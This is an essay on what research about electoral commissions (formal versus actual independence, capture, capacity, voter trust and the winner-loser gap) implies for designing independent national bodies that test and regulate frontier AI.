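# What electoral commissions show about designing independent AI oversight bodies

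## Electoral management bodies and the problem they share with AI regulators

An electoral management body is the institution, or group of institutions, that runs or supervises a country's elections. Its officials decide who may vote and who may stand for office, count the ballots and announce the winners. Almost all these decisions help some politicians and hurt others, and the same politicians usually appoint the body's leaders and approve its budget. For decades, countries have tried to set up electoral bodies that rival parties will accept despite this. Some have succeeded and many have not. Because their rules on appointments, tenure and budgets differ, their results can be compared.

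A national AI oversight body would be in much the same position. Such a body is a public or publicly authorised institution that tests, audits or regulates frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). If its inspectors judge a new model unsafe and hold up the release, the developer loses revenue and its competitors gain ground. The ministers or legislators who choose the body's head and set its budget also have a stake in its decisions. Their departments may buy the developer's products, they may want national companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, and they may count some AI executives as donors and others as opponents. A ruling party can sometimes appoint the electoral commission that oversees it, but a company cannot appoint its own regulator, so it has to work through the politicians who do. *Independence in Electoral Management* (Joseph, 2021), a primer for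 the intergovernmental International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA), likens electoral bodies with supervisory powers to central banks and financial-market regulators.

### What an electoral management body does

*Electoral Management Design* (Catt, Ellis and colleagues, 2014), International IDEA's standard handbook, defines an electoral management body as any institution with legal responsibility for some of five core tasks: determining who can vote, receiving and validating nominations of parties and candidates, conducting polling, counting votes, and tabulating them. Many such bodies also register voters, draw constituency boundaries, run voter education or settle disputes. The US Federal Election Commission only enforces campaign finance law, so it falls outside the definition, but parties have the same reasons to care who sits on it.

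Some electoral bodies only carry out rules that a legislature wrote, while others write rules themselves and judge complaints about them. In Brazil and Costa Rica, the electoral body is a court that does all three. Joseph warns that in politically fragile countries, wide powers may make interference more tempting, especially where the work involves electoral boundaries, the voter register or party finance. A body with little power is safer partly because politicians gain little by controlling it.

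### Three models and why one of them spread

In the independent model, a body legally separate from the executive branch runs the elections and has its own budget. India's 1949 constitution, for example, set up the Election Commission. In the governmental model, a ministry or local authorities under the executive run the elections and pay for them from their ordinary budget, as in Denmark. In the mixed model, government departments run the elections while a separate independent body sets policy or supervises. In the Netherlands, the interior ministry and municipalities produce the voting materials and organise the polling, while a seven-member Electoral Council registers parties and candidates and determines the final result. The ministry uses open recruitment to appoint the council members, who check its work.

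Joseph reports International IDEA's count from September 2021, in which 63.7 per cent of countries used the independent model, 20.5 per cent the governmental and 13.5 per cent the mixed. The remaining 2.3 per cent held no national elections. The proportions had barely changed since the handbook's 2014 survey of 217 countries and territories, which found 63, 23 and 12 per cent. Countries rarely switch models. Joseph found 17 changes between 2006 and 2021, all to the independent model, and the last country to go from independent to governmental was the Czech Republic in 1995. The percentages are less precise than they look, because some countries can be classified in more than one way. Catt and colleagues put British elections under the governmental model, whereas Joseph discusses Britain among the mixed arrangements, because an independent Electoral Commission regulates campaign finance there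 while local authorities run the polls.

The oldest democracies gave elections to a government ministry with little thought and left them there. A few countries set up separate bodies early. Canada created an elections office in 1920, and Costa Rica's 1949 constitution gave elections to a tribunal of judges after a history of executives undermining the vote. The large shift to separate bodies came with the new democracies of the late twentieth century in Latin America, Africa and Eastern Europe. In these countries, a ministry controlled by the governing party would otherwise have run the first competitive elections many voters had seen, and courts, civil society and opposition parties were often too new to restrain it.

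From the mid-1980s parties, journalists and observers also began to watch elections more closely. By the early 1990s, according to Catt and colleagues, the main problem in many countries had shifted from a lack of technical know-how to a "credibility gap", meaning that the public doubted the integrity and diligence of the people in charge. Democratic Audit's *Who runs elections and how can they be improved?* (2019) describes an international consensus at the start of that decade that an independent commission was important to keep governments from interfering in fragile new democracies. The case for such a commission rests heavily on how it appears to the public. International IDEA's *Electoral management during transition* recommends the independent model for most countries leaving authoritarian rule because bodies of the other two types may find it harder to gain a public reputation as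 impartial arbiters. A ministry might count every vote correctly and still be unable to convince people who had lived under a dictatorship that it had.

International bodies soon turned the advice into standards. In 1996 the United Nations called for an independent electoral authority in the states party to its covenant on civil and political rights, and the African Union adopted a similar commitment in 2007. In 2002, however, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, required independent commissions only where officials had no long tradition of independence from those in power. A country with a trusted civil service can therefore leave elections to a ministry. The number of states whose constitutions provided for independent electoral oversight rose from 11 in 1950 to 75 in 2013, according to Langford, Schiel and Wilson's *The Rise of Electoral Management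 Bodies*. Latin America drove the growth in the 1970s and sub-Saharan Africa in the 1990s.

Democratic Audit notes that most studies appeared many years after all this and gave very mixed results on whether an independent body was worth having.

### Independence on paper and in practice

One reason for the mixed results is that "independent" has two meanings. Formal (de jure) independence is a body's legal protection from political control, while actual (de facto) independence is how far it decides free of political control in practice. International IDEA's percentages measure only formal independence. ACE, an online encyclopaedia of elections, publishes the classification as its *World Survey*, with a note that it does not judge any body's performance or independence of action. The 17 countries that moved to the independent model include Syria, then under Bashar al-Assad, and Oman, an absolute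 monarchy.

Langford and colleagues measured the gap by comparing International IDEA's classification with ratings from Varieties of Democracy, a dataset in which country experts score, on a five-point scale, whether the electoral body has the autonomy from government to apply election law impartially. The correlation between model and rating was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation between the ratings and the independence of a country's judges was much higher, at 0.78.

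The first figure does not show that legal protection has no effect, because countries tend to adopt the independent model where people distrust the executive and leave elections to ministries where they do not. Stronger legal protection is therefore concentrated in the places where it is hardest to uphold, which alone would lower the correlation. ACE's *Case Studies on Electoral Management* titles its study of Sweden "Governmental in Form, Independent in Practice", a description that fits several old democracies.

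Formal protection fails in fairly well-known ways. In *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence*, a paper for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, Cheeseman and Elklit (2020) mention politicians who refuse to comply with a commission's lawful decisions, commissioners who are loyal to a party, and threats against those who are not. Sometimes the commissioners are sound, but their staff, or soldiers on loan for the election, quietly make the decisions instead.

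The extreme case is capture, the lasting control of a public body by an interest it is meant to check, such as a party, an unelected elite or, for a body that regulates companies, an industry. Capture can be legal. Hungary's parliament fills the National Election Commission by a two-thirds vote, a rule that would normally force the government to bargain with the opposition. But when the ruling coalition held two-thirds of the seats, Joseph writes, it could fill the commission alone. Electoral bodies have lost independence in more than one region. Latinoamérica21's *Voting is no longer enough* reports statistically significant declines in their independence from the executive in 25 countries.

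Independence is distinct from capacity, which is the staff, money and skill to do the job, and a body can have one without the other. A commission may fully control its budget and still have too little money to guard the ballot boxes. Langford and colleagues find that capacity correlates with national wealth, at 0.64. They also cite the political scientist Robert Pastor's point that in poor countries, where elections are harder to run, people easily interpret a technical fault as an attempt to steal the vote. Incompetence can thus damage the reputation for fairness that a body's legal status was supposed to give it. An AI regulator whose testers could not keep up with the models would run a similar risk, since a company could blame any adverse finding on ignorance or politics.

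Accountability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone else, is compatible with independence. In the independent model, the body still has to account for its money and performance, but to a legislature, a court or a head of state instead of a minister. Joseph recommends a permanent legislative committee with members balanced between the parties, and argues that a body with open books and a published record has better evidence with which to resist political attacks. The balance matters because a governing party that dominates the committee can use oversight to control the body.

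### The parts of formal independence

Cheeseman and Elklit give observers eleven criteria for judging a commission's independence, in three groups: institutional and leadership autonomy, functional and decision-making autonomy, and financial and budgetary autonomy. For each criterion, an assessor answers a set of questions and rates the commission highly satisfactory, fairly satisfactory or not satisfactory, then combines the ratings into an overall verdict. The method relies heavily on judgement. When Cheeseman and Elklit discussed Albania, Kenya and Nepal, they found none of the commissions highly independent, but in some cases could not easily tell a moderately independent commission from one that was not independent at all. They advise a fresh assessment for every election, because relations between a commission and the ruling party can change very quickly.

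A commission can have secure legal status even when its commissioners' positions are insecure, so it helps to distinguish the institution from its leaders. This distinction gives four parts of formal independence, which recur throughout the evidence on elections. The examples below come from Joseph.

| Part | What the law protects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | The body's separate legal existence, outside the command of a minister | India's constitution establishes the Election Commission, so an ordinary majority cannot abolish it |
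| Personnel | How members get and keep their posts, and the grounds for dismissing them | In South Korea the president, the National Assembly and the chief justice each choose three of nine commissioners, who serve six years to the president's five |
| Financial | The amount of money and the timing of its release | Canada pays its electoral body's continuing costs under a standing law and votes extra sums for election years |
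| Functional | The body's power to decide matters within its own remit | Canada's parliament reduced this power in 2014, when it limited the body's role in investigating campaign irregularities |

The Canadian entries show that a body can be well protected in one respect and exposed in another. They also show the weakness of an ordinary statute, which the next majority can rewrite. A constitution is harder to change, but Joseph notes that bodies founded on statute adapt more easily to new tasks such as regulating online campaigning. That flexibility would be very valuable to an AI regulator because the technology changes from month to month, but so would protection from a hostile majority.

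There are two ways to choose members so that a commission is impartial. One is to keep party people off it and appoint judges, academics or civil servants. The other, known as "mutual policing", is to seat all the main parties and let them watch each other. Countries in Central and Eastern Europe chose mutual policing after 1989 because the old secret police had left so few people whom everyone trusted. However, a commission with equal numbers on each side may deadlock, with neither side having enough votes for the commission to act.

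### What would count as success

The obvious measure of a good electoral body is electoral integrity, the extent to which an election meets accepted standards before, during and after the vote. Another is credibility, the willingness of rival sides, including the side that loses by a decision, to accept the body's decisions as fair. Cheeseman and Elklit trace credibility to independence and performance. They divide performance into capacity and governance, which includes open procurement, regular contact with the parties and a united leadership. They point out that people may reject an accurate result if they think the commission is compromised.

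Langford and colleagues cite work by Svitlana Chernykh and Milan Svolik on countries prone to electoral violence, where both sides may be more likely to accept a result if the electoral body is moderately biased towards the incumbent, because the incumbent then has less reason to reject it. Most scholars take the other view, that electoral bodies need autonomy to run free and fair elections. Still, acceptance and fairness need to be measured separately, and the losing side in a dispute is sometimes the government.

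At least one losing candidate or party rejects the result in 20 per cent of national elections (International IDEA, 2024), which is often enough for researchers to study which features of an electoral commission make losers accept its decisions. They can observe the commission's model, the four parts of its formal independence, its capacity and how its members vote. They can also observe how defeated parties behave, how much confidence their voters have and whether violence follows. If legal separation were the feature that mattered, losers would accept results more readily under the independent model than under the other two, once researchers had allowed for the kinds of country that choose it.

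For an AI oversight body, the losing side could be either the developer whose model fails a test or the party out of office, which will one day take power and decide whether to keep the regulator.

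## Cross-national comparisons of independent, governmental and mixed bodies

Political scientists have compared dozens of countries to find out whether independent commissions run better elections. They score the quality of each election, record what kind of body ran it, and use regression, a statistical method that estimates how the score varies with one factor when others, such as national wealth, stay the same. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it.

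The findings seem to conflict. Studies of Latin America and Africa favour independent commissions, while most worldwide studies find that they make no difference or are associated with worse elections. Part of the conflict arises because some researchers measured independence by a body's legal model and others by how free it was of political control in practice. The rest comes largely from the kinds of country that choose commissions.

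### Presidential elections in Latin America

Hartlyn, McCoy and Mustillo reported the largest benefit in *Electoral Governance Matters* (2008), also published in Spanish as *La importancia de la gobernanza electoral y la calidad de las elecciones* (2009). They studied 104 elections in 19 countries between 1980 and April 2003 and classed each as acceptable, flawed or unacceptable, mainly from the reports of national and international observers. Acceptable elections were broadly fair and technically sound. Flawed elections had serious defects that did not change who became president. Unacceptable elections were so bad that the result did not reflect the voters' will. Specialists on each country then checked the coding, which led to minor changes in two cases.

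Hartlyn and colleagues first classified commissions by who appointed the members and whether people saw the appointees as independent at the time. In some commissions one party had enough members to take most decisions alone. In others several parties shared control, or all the members were professionals chosen on merit by the appointing institutions. A few commissions combined party members with independents, but they were too rare to tell much about. With no president or ruling party in the race and other factors at their average, the estimated probability of an acceptable election was 0.48 under one-party control, 0.85 under shared control and 0.98 under independent professionals. Most of the gain came from ending one party's control, which a commission made up of party members could achieve if several parties shared control.

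They also built an index from the text of constitutions and laws alone. It gave up to eight points for appointment rules, with more points where several institutions or civil society took part. It gave up to two more where commissioners' terms outlasted those of the politicians who appointed them. The appointment score had no significant effect on its own. In countries with little corruption, however, better appointment rules significantly raised the chance of an acceptable election, and this effect faded as corruption increased. Peru had the highest score in the region, ten out of ten, yet its electoral body became politicised under President Alberto Fujimori. A wealthy democracy setting up an AI regulator would be closer to the low-corruption countries, where the written rules had more effect.

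Only three elections under professional commissions fell short of acceptable. One was Peru's in 1995, when Fujimori was seeking re-election three years after seizing extra powers. In the other two, Haiti's in 1990 and Venezuela's in July 2000, the main problem was competence. Haiti's provisional body lacked technical skill and money, and Venezuela's new one had two months to prepare. El Salvador and Uruguay held acceptable elections with party members on their commissions, so independent professionals were not essential. In the Dominican Republic, by contrast, a simple majority of the Senate could choose the whole commission, and three of five presidential elections were flawed or unacceptable.

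Election quality also depended on the stakes for those in power. When a sitting president ran again and won, 71 per cent of elections were flawed or unacceptable, compared with 15 per cent when the ruling party lost power. Part of this difference is circular, because a president who cheats successfully is counted among the winners, but the regressions also linked a sitting president's candidacy to a greater risk of an unacceptable election.

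These results do not show that commissions do better than ministries, because the membership categories cover only kinds of commission. The membership measure is also close to actual independence, because it includes how people saw the appointees. A president who accepts respected neutrals may never have meant to cheat. Hartlyn and colleagues controlled for each country's level of democracy in the year before the election, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

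According to James and Garnett's *Are polarised elections the hardest to deliver* (2023), Carolien van Ham and Staffan Lindberg's *When Guardians Matter Most* (2015) showed that the effect of a body's legal design differs between transitional and established democracies, and between countries with good and bad government. An average over all countries can hide such differences, which may be one reason regional and worldwide studies disagree.

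### Worldwide studies

According to James and Garnett, Sarah Birch's *Electoral Malpractice* (2011) reported a negative relationship between formal independence and election quality, while Pippa Norris's *Why Elections Fail* (2015) found no significant effect. Norris also compared 65 countries and found that electoral bodies performed better where the civil service as a whole was impartial and professional.

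Birch returned to the question with Van Ham, using much more data. *Getting away with foul play* (Birch and Van Ham, 2017) covered 1,047 national elections under 156 electoral regimes between 1990 and 2012. It measured electoral integrity by averaging country experts' ratings of vote buying, government intimidation, violence and other irregularities such as ballot-stuffing, on a scale from 0 to 4. Birch and Van Ham left out ratings of the electoral body and the media so that the same judgement would not appear as both cause and effect. They measured formal independence using International IDEA's three models as they stood in 2006, and actual independence using expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy dataset, also on a scale from 0 to 4.

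Countries with the governmental model had better elections on average. After Birch and Van Ham controlled for wealth, region and other factors, the independent model had a slightly negative effect that was not statistically significant. Established democracies, many of which leave elections to ministries or mixed arrangements, account for some of this pattern. Among the other countries, those with formally independent bodies had better elections, but this difference was not significant either.

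Actual independence had a large effect. A rise from the lowest rating to the highest was associated with a gain of about 1.3 points in electoral integrity, roughly a third of the scale. Few reforms could move a country that far, since the lowest rating means the government openly controls the body and the highest means the body is fully impartial. If the effect is the same at every step of the scale, a reform that raised actual independence by one point would add about 0.3 points of integrity.

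For actual independence, Birch and Van Ham could compare each country with itself at different dates (fixed effects). This removes the influence of traits that do not change, such as colonial history. They had only one classification of the legal model per country, so their estimate for the legal model depends on comparing countries that differ in many other ways. When they repeated the analysis using only elections from 2007 to 2012, after the classification, the result was much the same.

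James and Garnett reached a similar conclusion from newer data, with a different measure of quality. They drew on 4,591 expert assessments of 480 elections in 169 countries between mid-2012 and the end of 2021. They used eight of the survey's questions, including whether the elections were well managed and the authorities open to scrutiny, to build an index from 0 to 1 of how well each country's electoral body performed. In the fullest regression, countries with the independent model scored 0.01 higher than those with the governmental model, and countries with the mixed model scored 0.02 lower, but neither difference was significant. Independence in practice, capacity and control of corruption were all associated with better performance, and political polarisation with slightly worse performance. The top five included Costa Rica, whose electoral tribunal is independent, and Denmark and Switzerland,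 where local authorities run elections.

Langford and colleagues used data on 153 states from 1950 to 2019 to test whether writing an independent electoral body into the constitution reduces widespread concern that an election will not be free and fair, or widespread violence around it. Constitutional protection had no significant effect on concern. States whose electoral bodies had more actual independence saw less concern, but the paper's conclusion inconsistently credits only capacity with raising confidence. Langford and colleagues also found that as independent bodies spread worldwide, the average rating for actual independence did not rise comparably.

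Desatova and Alexander (2022) report that many studies find actual independence strongly beneficial, but find only weak correlations, or none, for formal independence. They name Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Thailand and Venezuela as countries whose electoral bodies are autonomous in law but have little independence in practice.

### How far to trust expert ratings

Almost every finding about electoral bodies' actual independence depends on experts' opinions, and the experts know how the elections turned out. An expert who has watched a ruling party steal an election is likely to conclude that the party controlled the electoral body, whatever its officials did. When the same experts rate both the body and the election, dislike of the government may lower both scores. The Varieties of Democracy project combines several experts' answers and adjusts for differences in how they use the scale, but this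 does not correct for an impression they all share.

James and Garnett's index is more open to this objection than Birch and Van Ham's measure. Two of its eight questions ask whether officials were fair and whether the authorities were impartial, so part of its correlation with actual independence is built in. Their data also consist of one average per country, and they assume that independence and capacity affect performance, not the other way round. They argue that such traits develop over a longer period than the elections in the study, which is plausible but doesn't test the assumption.

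Expert ratings of a whole country also reveal little about credibility, because a losing party may reject an election that experts consider clean. Researchers learn more about credibility from surveys of voters and politicians.

### Why a useful reform can look harmful

Birch and Van Ham point out that many countries set up independent bodies in response to bad elections. This reverse causation makes a simple comparison misleading, because it can't separate how commissions affect elections from how bad elections lead to commissions.

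In an invented example, nine countries begin with ministries running their elections. Three already hold good elections and see no need for change. Of the six with bad elections, three create independent commissions and three keep their ministries.

| Invented group of three countries | Integrity before (0–4) | Integrity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good elections, ministry stays | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
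| Bad elections, commission replaces ministry | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Bad elections, ministry stays | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.4 |

In this example, the best estimate is that a commission raises integrity by 0.6 points. Each country that adopted one improved by a full point, but similar countries without commissions also improved by 0.4, perhaps because newspapers became freer everywhere. Subtracting the second change from the first gives 0.6. If a researcher saw only the scores afterwards, commissions would appear to lower integrity by almost half a point, because the three countries with commissions average 2.0 and the six with ministries average 2.45.

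Real data rarely allow this last calculation. When Birch and Van Ham wrote, International IDEA's classification existed only for 2006 and 2014, which left little chance to compare the same country before and after a change of model. Countries sometimes replace their constitution and government at the same time as their electoral body. They may also change models after an unusually bad election, when the next one would probably have been better anyway. Regression can control for wealth or the general level of democracy, but not for unmeasured factors such as how strongly the ruling party wants to cheat.

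This problem probably affects one of Langford and colleagues' results. States that protected an independent electoral body in the constitution had somewhat more electoral violence, although the result was significant only by a loose standard. The more likely explanation is that countries with a history of violent elections wanted this protection, since it is hard to see how a constitutional clause would cause violence. Langford and colleagues leave open how much good electoral bodies strengthen democracy and how much stable democracies tend to build good electoral bodies.

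The worldwide studies are therefore weak evidence that formal independence is useless. Donors and advisers sometimes came close to claiming that the independent model would reliably produce good elections wherever a country adopted it, and the studies are better evidence against that claim.

### Which legal protections matter

The three models may be too crude to show an effect. The independent model can include both a commission whose members the president can dismiss at will and one whose members have secure terms. Van Ham and Garnett, in *Building Better Electoral Management*, suggested that these crude categories explained much of the disagreement between earlier studies, and set out to collect better data on appointment procedures, budgets and formal powers.

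Their evidence came from two linked surveys, which James, Garnett and colleagues describe in *Electoral management and the organisational determinants of electoral integrity*. In 2016 and 2017 a senior official at each of 78 organisations in 72 countries answered questions about the organisation's structure, staff and money. Officials described their electoral body as independent in about 72 per cent of countries and as governmental in 21 per cent, and chose neither description in the rest. The sample covers rich and poor countries on six continents, but James and colleagues warn that the bodies that replied may not be typical.

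In the version they published in 2019, van Ham and Garnett split formal independence into four dimensions. They looked for a direct effect of the law on elections, and added the question of whether the law makes a body more independent in practice, which might then improve elections. Desatova and Alexander report that van Ham and Garnett found no evidence of a direct effect on the quality of elections, but James and Garnett report that the detailed legal structure did appear to shape actual independence.

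Legal protection could improve elections by increasing commissions' actual independence, yet the effect could be very hard to detect. Suppose better legal protection raises actual independence by half a point on the 0-to-4 scale. On Birch and Van Ham's estimate, integrity would then rise by about 0.16 points, which a comparison of some 70 countries could easily miss. Researchers have good evidence that actual independence goes with better elections, but weaker evidence that law produces actual independence. James and colleagues say that this link "may not be that strong".

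*Understanding election commissions as interdependent institutions*, from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), treats independence as a spectrum with several dimensions and warns against adding them up, because some matter more than others. The Latin American index offers one clue about which legal protections matter more. When Hartlyn and colleagues tested its two parts separately, appointment rules had a significant effect and length of tenure did not. However, tenure was scored only 0, 1 or 2, and so little variation made an effect harder to detect.

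### Staff and money

Capacity is the other feature that repeatedly goes with better elections. Birch and Van Ham found that it improved integrity even after controlling for actual independence, and James and Garnett found that capacity and independence had effects of similar size. Langford and colleagues estimated that when capacity rises from the bottom of the scale to the world average in democracies, the share of elections with widespread violence falls from 72 to 32 per cent, and the share with widespread concern about fairness falls from 70 to about 42 per cent. In other countries, concern falls less, from 54 to 44 per cent, and violence hardly changes, from 24 to 22 per cent.

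A very weak electoral body may be especially risky in a democracy, because parties that might win have a reason to fight over a late or muddled count. In an autocracy, the result is seldom in doubt.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of money and staff. The experts were asked whether the electoral body had enough staff and resources for a well-run national election, and many would answer no if they had just seen a badly run one. Capacity also tends to come with national wealth, which brings better roads, literacy and policing that also help elections run well.

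Electoral bodies' budgets are hard to compare across countries. In the surveys that James and colleagues describe, 46 countries reported budgets averaging about $7 per inhabitant, adjusted for local prices. The figures ranged from less than one cent in Afghanistan and Mozambique to $39 in Zimbabwe, but these differences have more to do with accounting than with quality. Some bodies register voters and others do not, and foreign donors may pay large bills that never enter the body's budget. In the same surveys, 39 per cent of the bodies received money from international organisations and 20 per cent from foreign governments. Garnett instead used the quality of an electoral body's website as a sign of its capacity, and found that it predicted the quality of elections.

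Comparisons within one country avoid many of these difficulties, because local offices work under the same law and political system. Langford and colleagues cite Alistair Clark's study of British electoral registration officers, which found that better-funded offices consistently performed better. They also cite research on England and Wales after the 2008 financial crisis, when cuts led local authorities to do less to reach voters before elections, and turnout then fell. It is difficult to separate the effect of the cuts from other causes of the fall, but British offices are still much easier to compare than countries as different as Afghanistan and Zimbabwe.

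Management may affect electoral bodies' performance as much as funding does. In a survey of electoral staff in 51 countries, Toby James found better performance where employees had more say in decisions. James and three colleagues argued in Democratic Audit for more resources, better working conditions and a better gender balance. About 62 per cent of the 2,029 staff who answered the personnel survey agreed that skill and merit decide who gets a job. That figure may be too favourable to the field as a whole, because each electoral body chose whether to send out the questionnaire.

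Evidence on capacity is easier to apply to the design of a regulator than evidence on independence, because a legislature can supply money and trained people directly but can only write rules that it hopes will produce actual independence.

### When courts, media and civil society make up for a weak commission

Institutions other than the electoral body can also stop or expose cheating. Judges hear disputes, journalists publicise abuses, and civil society groups observe the polls and campaign for reform. Birch and Van Ham tested whether these institutions could compensate for a partisan electoral body, an effect they call substitution.

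Free courts, media and civil society were each associated with higher electoral integrity, and the benefit of each shrank as the electoral body's actual independence increased. The benefit from courts and civil society was no longer significant once the body's independence rating reached about 2 out of 4, and the benefit from the media once it reached about 3. The rating was below the first threshold in 34 per cent of elections and below the second in 57 per cent, so the result does not depend on a few unusual cases. Experts saw some problem with the body's autonomy in 40 per cent of elections, but rated about a third of those elections free and fair.

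Partly free institutions helped much less. Partly independent courts and partly free civil society groups did not significantly improve elections, although partly free media did. The finding for the media was the most robust. The compensating effect of civil society disappeared when Birch and Van Ham used a different dataset or included elections before 1990, and the effect of courts weakened somewhat when they checked whether individual countries were driving the results.

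Countries with a captured electoral body but fully independent judges are also uncommon. The independence of the two is closely correlated, and a government that controls one can usually control the other. Courts and the press are therefore most useful as substitutes in countries where the government controls the electoral body but does not yet control them. They also need evidence that outsiders can obtain. Thousands of voters and party agents see what happens at polling stations, but few people outside an AI company would see what happened in a test of an unreleased model.

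Birch and Van Ham illustrate the effect with three African countries. In The Gambia, Yahya Jammeh took power in a 1994 coup and won the presidency two years later under a constitution that let him choose the electoral commissioners. The commission's rating for actual independence rarely rose above 1.5, yet electoral integrity stayed fairly high from 2002 to 2011. Birch and Van Ham credit the courts. In 2005 the commission planned to let people vote in four by-elections with a valid voter's card even if their names were missing from the main register. Opposition leaders argued that this invited fraud, and the High Court blocked the plan one day before the vote.

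The Gambian case is less encouraging than its scores suggest. Jammeh's party won the national elections of 2001, 2002, 2006 and 2007 comfortably, while the government harassed the independent press. Because the integrity score covers vote buying, intimidation, violence and fraud, a country can do fairly well on it even if the opposition has little chance to campaign. Malawi, which Langford and colleagues mention, is a stronger example of court intervention. After the 2019 election, the constitutional court found that the electoral commission had announced the results without dealing with complaints. It ordered a new election within 150 days, and the opposition won.

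In Madagascar, the media did more to protect elections than the judges, who gradually came under political control. The electoral authorities' rating stayed below 1.3 from 1990 to 2009, but all seven elections between 1992 and 2007 scored above the midpoint for integrity. Private radio stations, which the opposition set up from 1991, had helped to force out the authoritarian president Didier Ratsiraka. He later returned to office, and in the 2001 election his challenger claimed outright victory while he insisted on a second round. Months of protest followed, some of it violent, before he fled abroad. Independent media helped to make him eventually accept defeat, but a commission that both sides trusted might have settled the dispute when the votes were counted.

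Guinea-Bissau had neither a trusted electoral body nor independent judges, but it did have an active civil society. For the 2005 election, a coalition of about 40 organisations campaigned for a peaceful vote and informally observed the polls, although the law did not provide for domestic observers. The country's elections averaged 2.43 for integrity between 1990 and 2012.

Birch and Van Ham chose these three countries because they fit the theory, so the cases show how substitution might work but do not test it. The cases also show a limit to substitution. Civic groups and radio stations helped keep the voting reasonably clean, but they could not stop the losers from seeking power outside elections. Soldiers overthrew the government of Guinea-Bissau in 1998, 2003 and 2012, and Madagascar's president lost power in what was effectively a coup in 2009.

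## Surveys of voters and politicians on confidence in elections

Voters' and politicians' confidence in election results often differs from expert ratings of how well the elections are run, so it has to be measured by asking them. *Causes and Consequences of Confidence in Democratic Elections* (Donovan and Bowler, 2026) compares answers from large international surveys with expert ratings for six countries. The table shows the share of people who said that votes were counted fairly, or that election officials were fair, "very often" or "fairly often".

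| Country | Experts' rating of electoral integrity (0–100) | Say the count is often fair | Say officials are often fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 84 | 95% | 95% |
| Italy | 72 | 71% | 85% |
| Austria | 71 | 90% | 89% |
| Brazil | 70 | 46% | 49% |
| United States | 54 | 78% | 69% |
| Mexico | 53 | 33% | 31% |

Experts rate elections in Austria, Italy and Brazil almost equally, but Austrians are about twice as likely as Brazilians to trust the count. Experts also rate American and Mexican elections about equally, but Americans are more than twice as likely as Mexicans to trust the count. Part of the mismatch arises because experts judge the whole contest, including money and campaigning, while these two questions cover only the count and the officials. But a mismatch remains when the question is broader. Across 38 democracies, the correlation between experts' ratings and general confidence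 in elections was 0.47, and it weakened when less democratic countries were included.

People with little confidence in elections also tend to have little confidence in banks, newspapers, universities and charities. Some distrust of an electoral commission is therefore distrust of institutions in general, which no reform of the commission would remove.

### The winner-loser gap

Supporters of the side that lost an election trust the process less than supporters of the side that won. Political scientists call this difference the winner-loser gap and have found it in most democracies they have studied. *Public trust in elections* (Kerr and Lührmann, 2017) measured it among 59,904 people in 47 countries, who rated how often votes in their country were counted fairly, from 1 (not at all often) to 4 (very often). Supporters of the winning party gave ratings about 0.3 points higher than otherwise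 similar people. *Perceptions of Electoral Fairness* (Klassen, 2014), a doctoral thesis based on surveys in 80 countries, found the gap in Africa, the Americas and Europe, with the widest in Africa and the narrowest in Europe.

In a divided country, the gap in trust between the winning and losing parties' supporters is a better test of an electoral body than average confidence. Suppose two countries each have two parties of equal size, and 60 per cent of voters in each country trust the commission. In the first country, 60 per cent of each party's supporters trust it. In the second, 90 per cent of the winning party's supporters trust it but only 30 per cent of the losing party's do, so the commission has persuaded half as many of the voters who had a reason to object as in the first country. If the other party wins the next election, these figures may swap, and the average will still be 60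 per cent.

Losers also seem to pay more attention to how fair an election was. In *Politicians, Electoral Integrity, and Electoral Management Bodies*, Gaspard (2025) used 26,183 survey responses from parliamentary candidates on how satisfied they were with the way democracy worked in their country, counting candidates as winners if their party was in the cabinet. Losing candidates were much more satisfied where experts rated electoral integrity higher, while winning candidates were about equally satisfied whatever the rating. Ordinary voters may be less willing to overlook problems when their own side wins. Gaspard cites earlier research by Jessica Fortin-Rittberger and colleagues, who found that fraud lowered satisfaction among citizens who had backed the winner as well as those who had backed the loser.

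A wide gap between winners' and losers' confidence is sometimes justified, as when a ruling party controls the commission and steals the election. A narrow gap can mean that both sides distrust the commission equally, or that opposition supporters are afraid to answer honestly. The most useful sign of a trusted body is high confidence among the losers of several consecutive elections in which different parties lost.

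### Independence in practice and a critical press

Kerr and Lührmann examined whether voters notice when a commission is free of political control. They used the same expert ratings of actual independence as Birch and Van Ham, and controlled for national wealth, the electoral system and each person's age, education, poverty and party. Each additional point of independence, on a scale from 0 to 4, was associated with a rise of about 0.33 points in trust in the count, roughly the same as the difference between people who backed the winner and people who didn't. People in the same country also agreed more about the count where the commission was more independent.

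Kerr and Lührmann also found that trust was lower where more of the major newspapers and broadcasters routinely criticised the government. On their four-point scale, Rwandans gave their vote count an average of 3.08, compared with 2.60 for Ghanaians and 2.57 for Mexicans, although they name Rwanda as a place where the government blatantly manipulated election administration without a public outcry. Their explanation is that people who hear only the government's account seldom learn about manipulation. Fear is another possibility, since some people in authoritarian countries will not tell an interviewer that the count was crooked, and the survey answers would look the same in either case.

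Kerr and Lührmann also tested whether independence matters more to voters when the press is critical. In the countries with the least critical media, predicted trust was about 3 however independent the electoral body was. In the countries with the most critical media, it rose from below 2 under the least independent bodies to above 3 under the most independent. The interaction term was not statistically significant, so the evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the separate effects of independence and media criticism. If the pattern is real, a critical press lowers trust mainly in commissions under political control, which voters have reason to distrust.

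Reformers face what Kerr and Lührmann call a "paradox of media freedom". If a government frees the press and the electoral commission at the same time, public trust may stagnate or fall because voters hear about old abuses just as officials are ending them. A new AI regulator could face the same problem if it published its failures more openly than the ministry it replaced. High poll ratings for a regulator would mean little if journalists could not examine its work.

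### Why formal independence often goes with distrust

Klassen looked at the law instead of the practice. He matched the survey answers to ACE's and International IDEA's descriptions of each country's electoral body, and found that people mostly did not think elections were fairer where the body had the features that handbooks recommend. Fixed terms for members were associated with lower perceived fairness, as was reporting to the legislature or the courts instead of the executive. Appointment by the legislature or the courts had a weaker negative association. Rules on who set the body's budget and controlled its spending made no measurable difference on their own.

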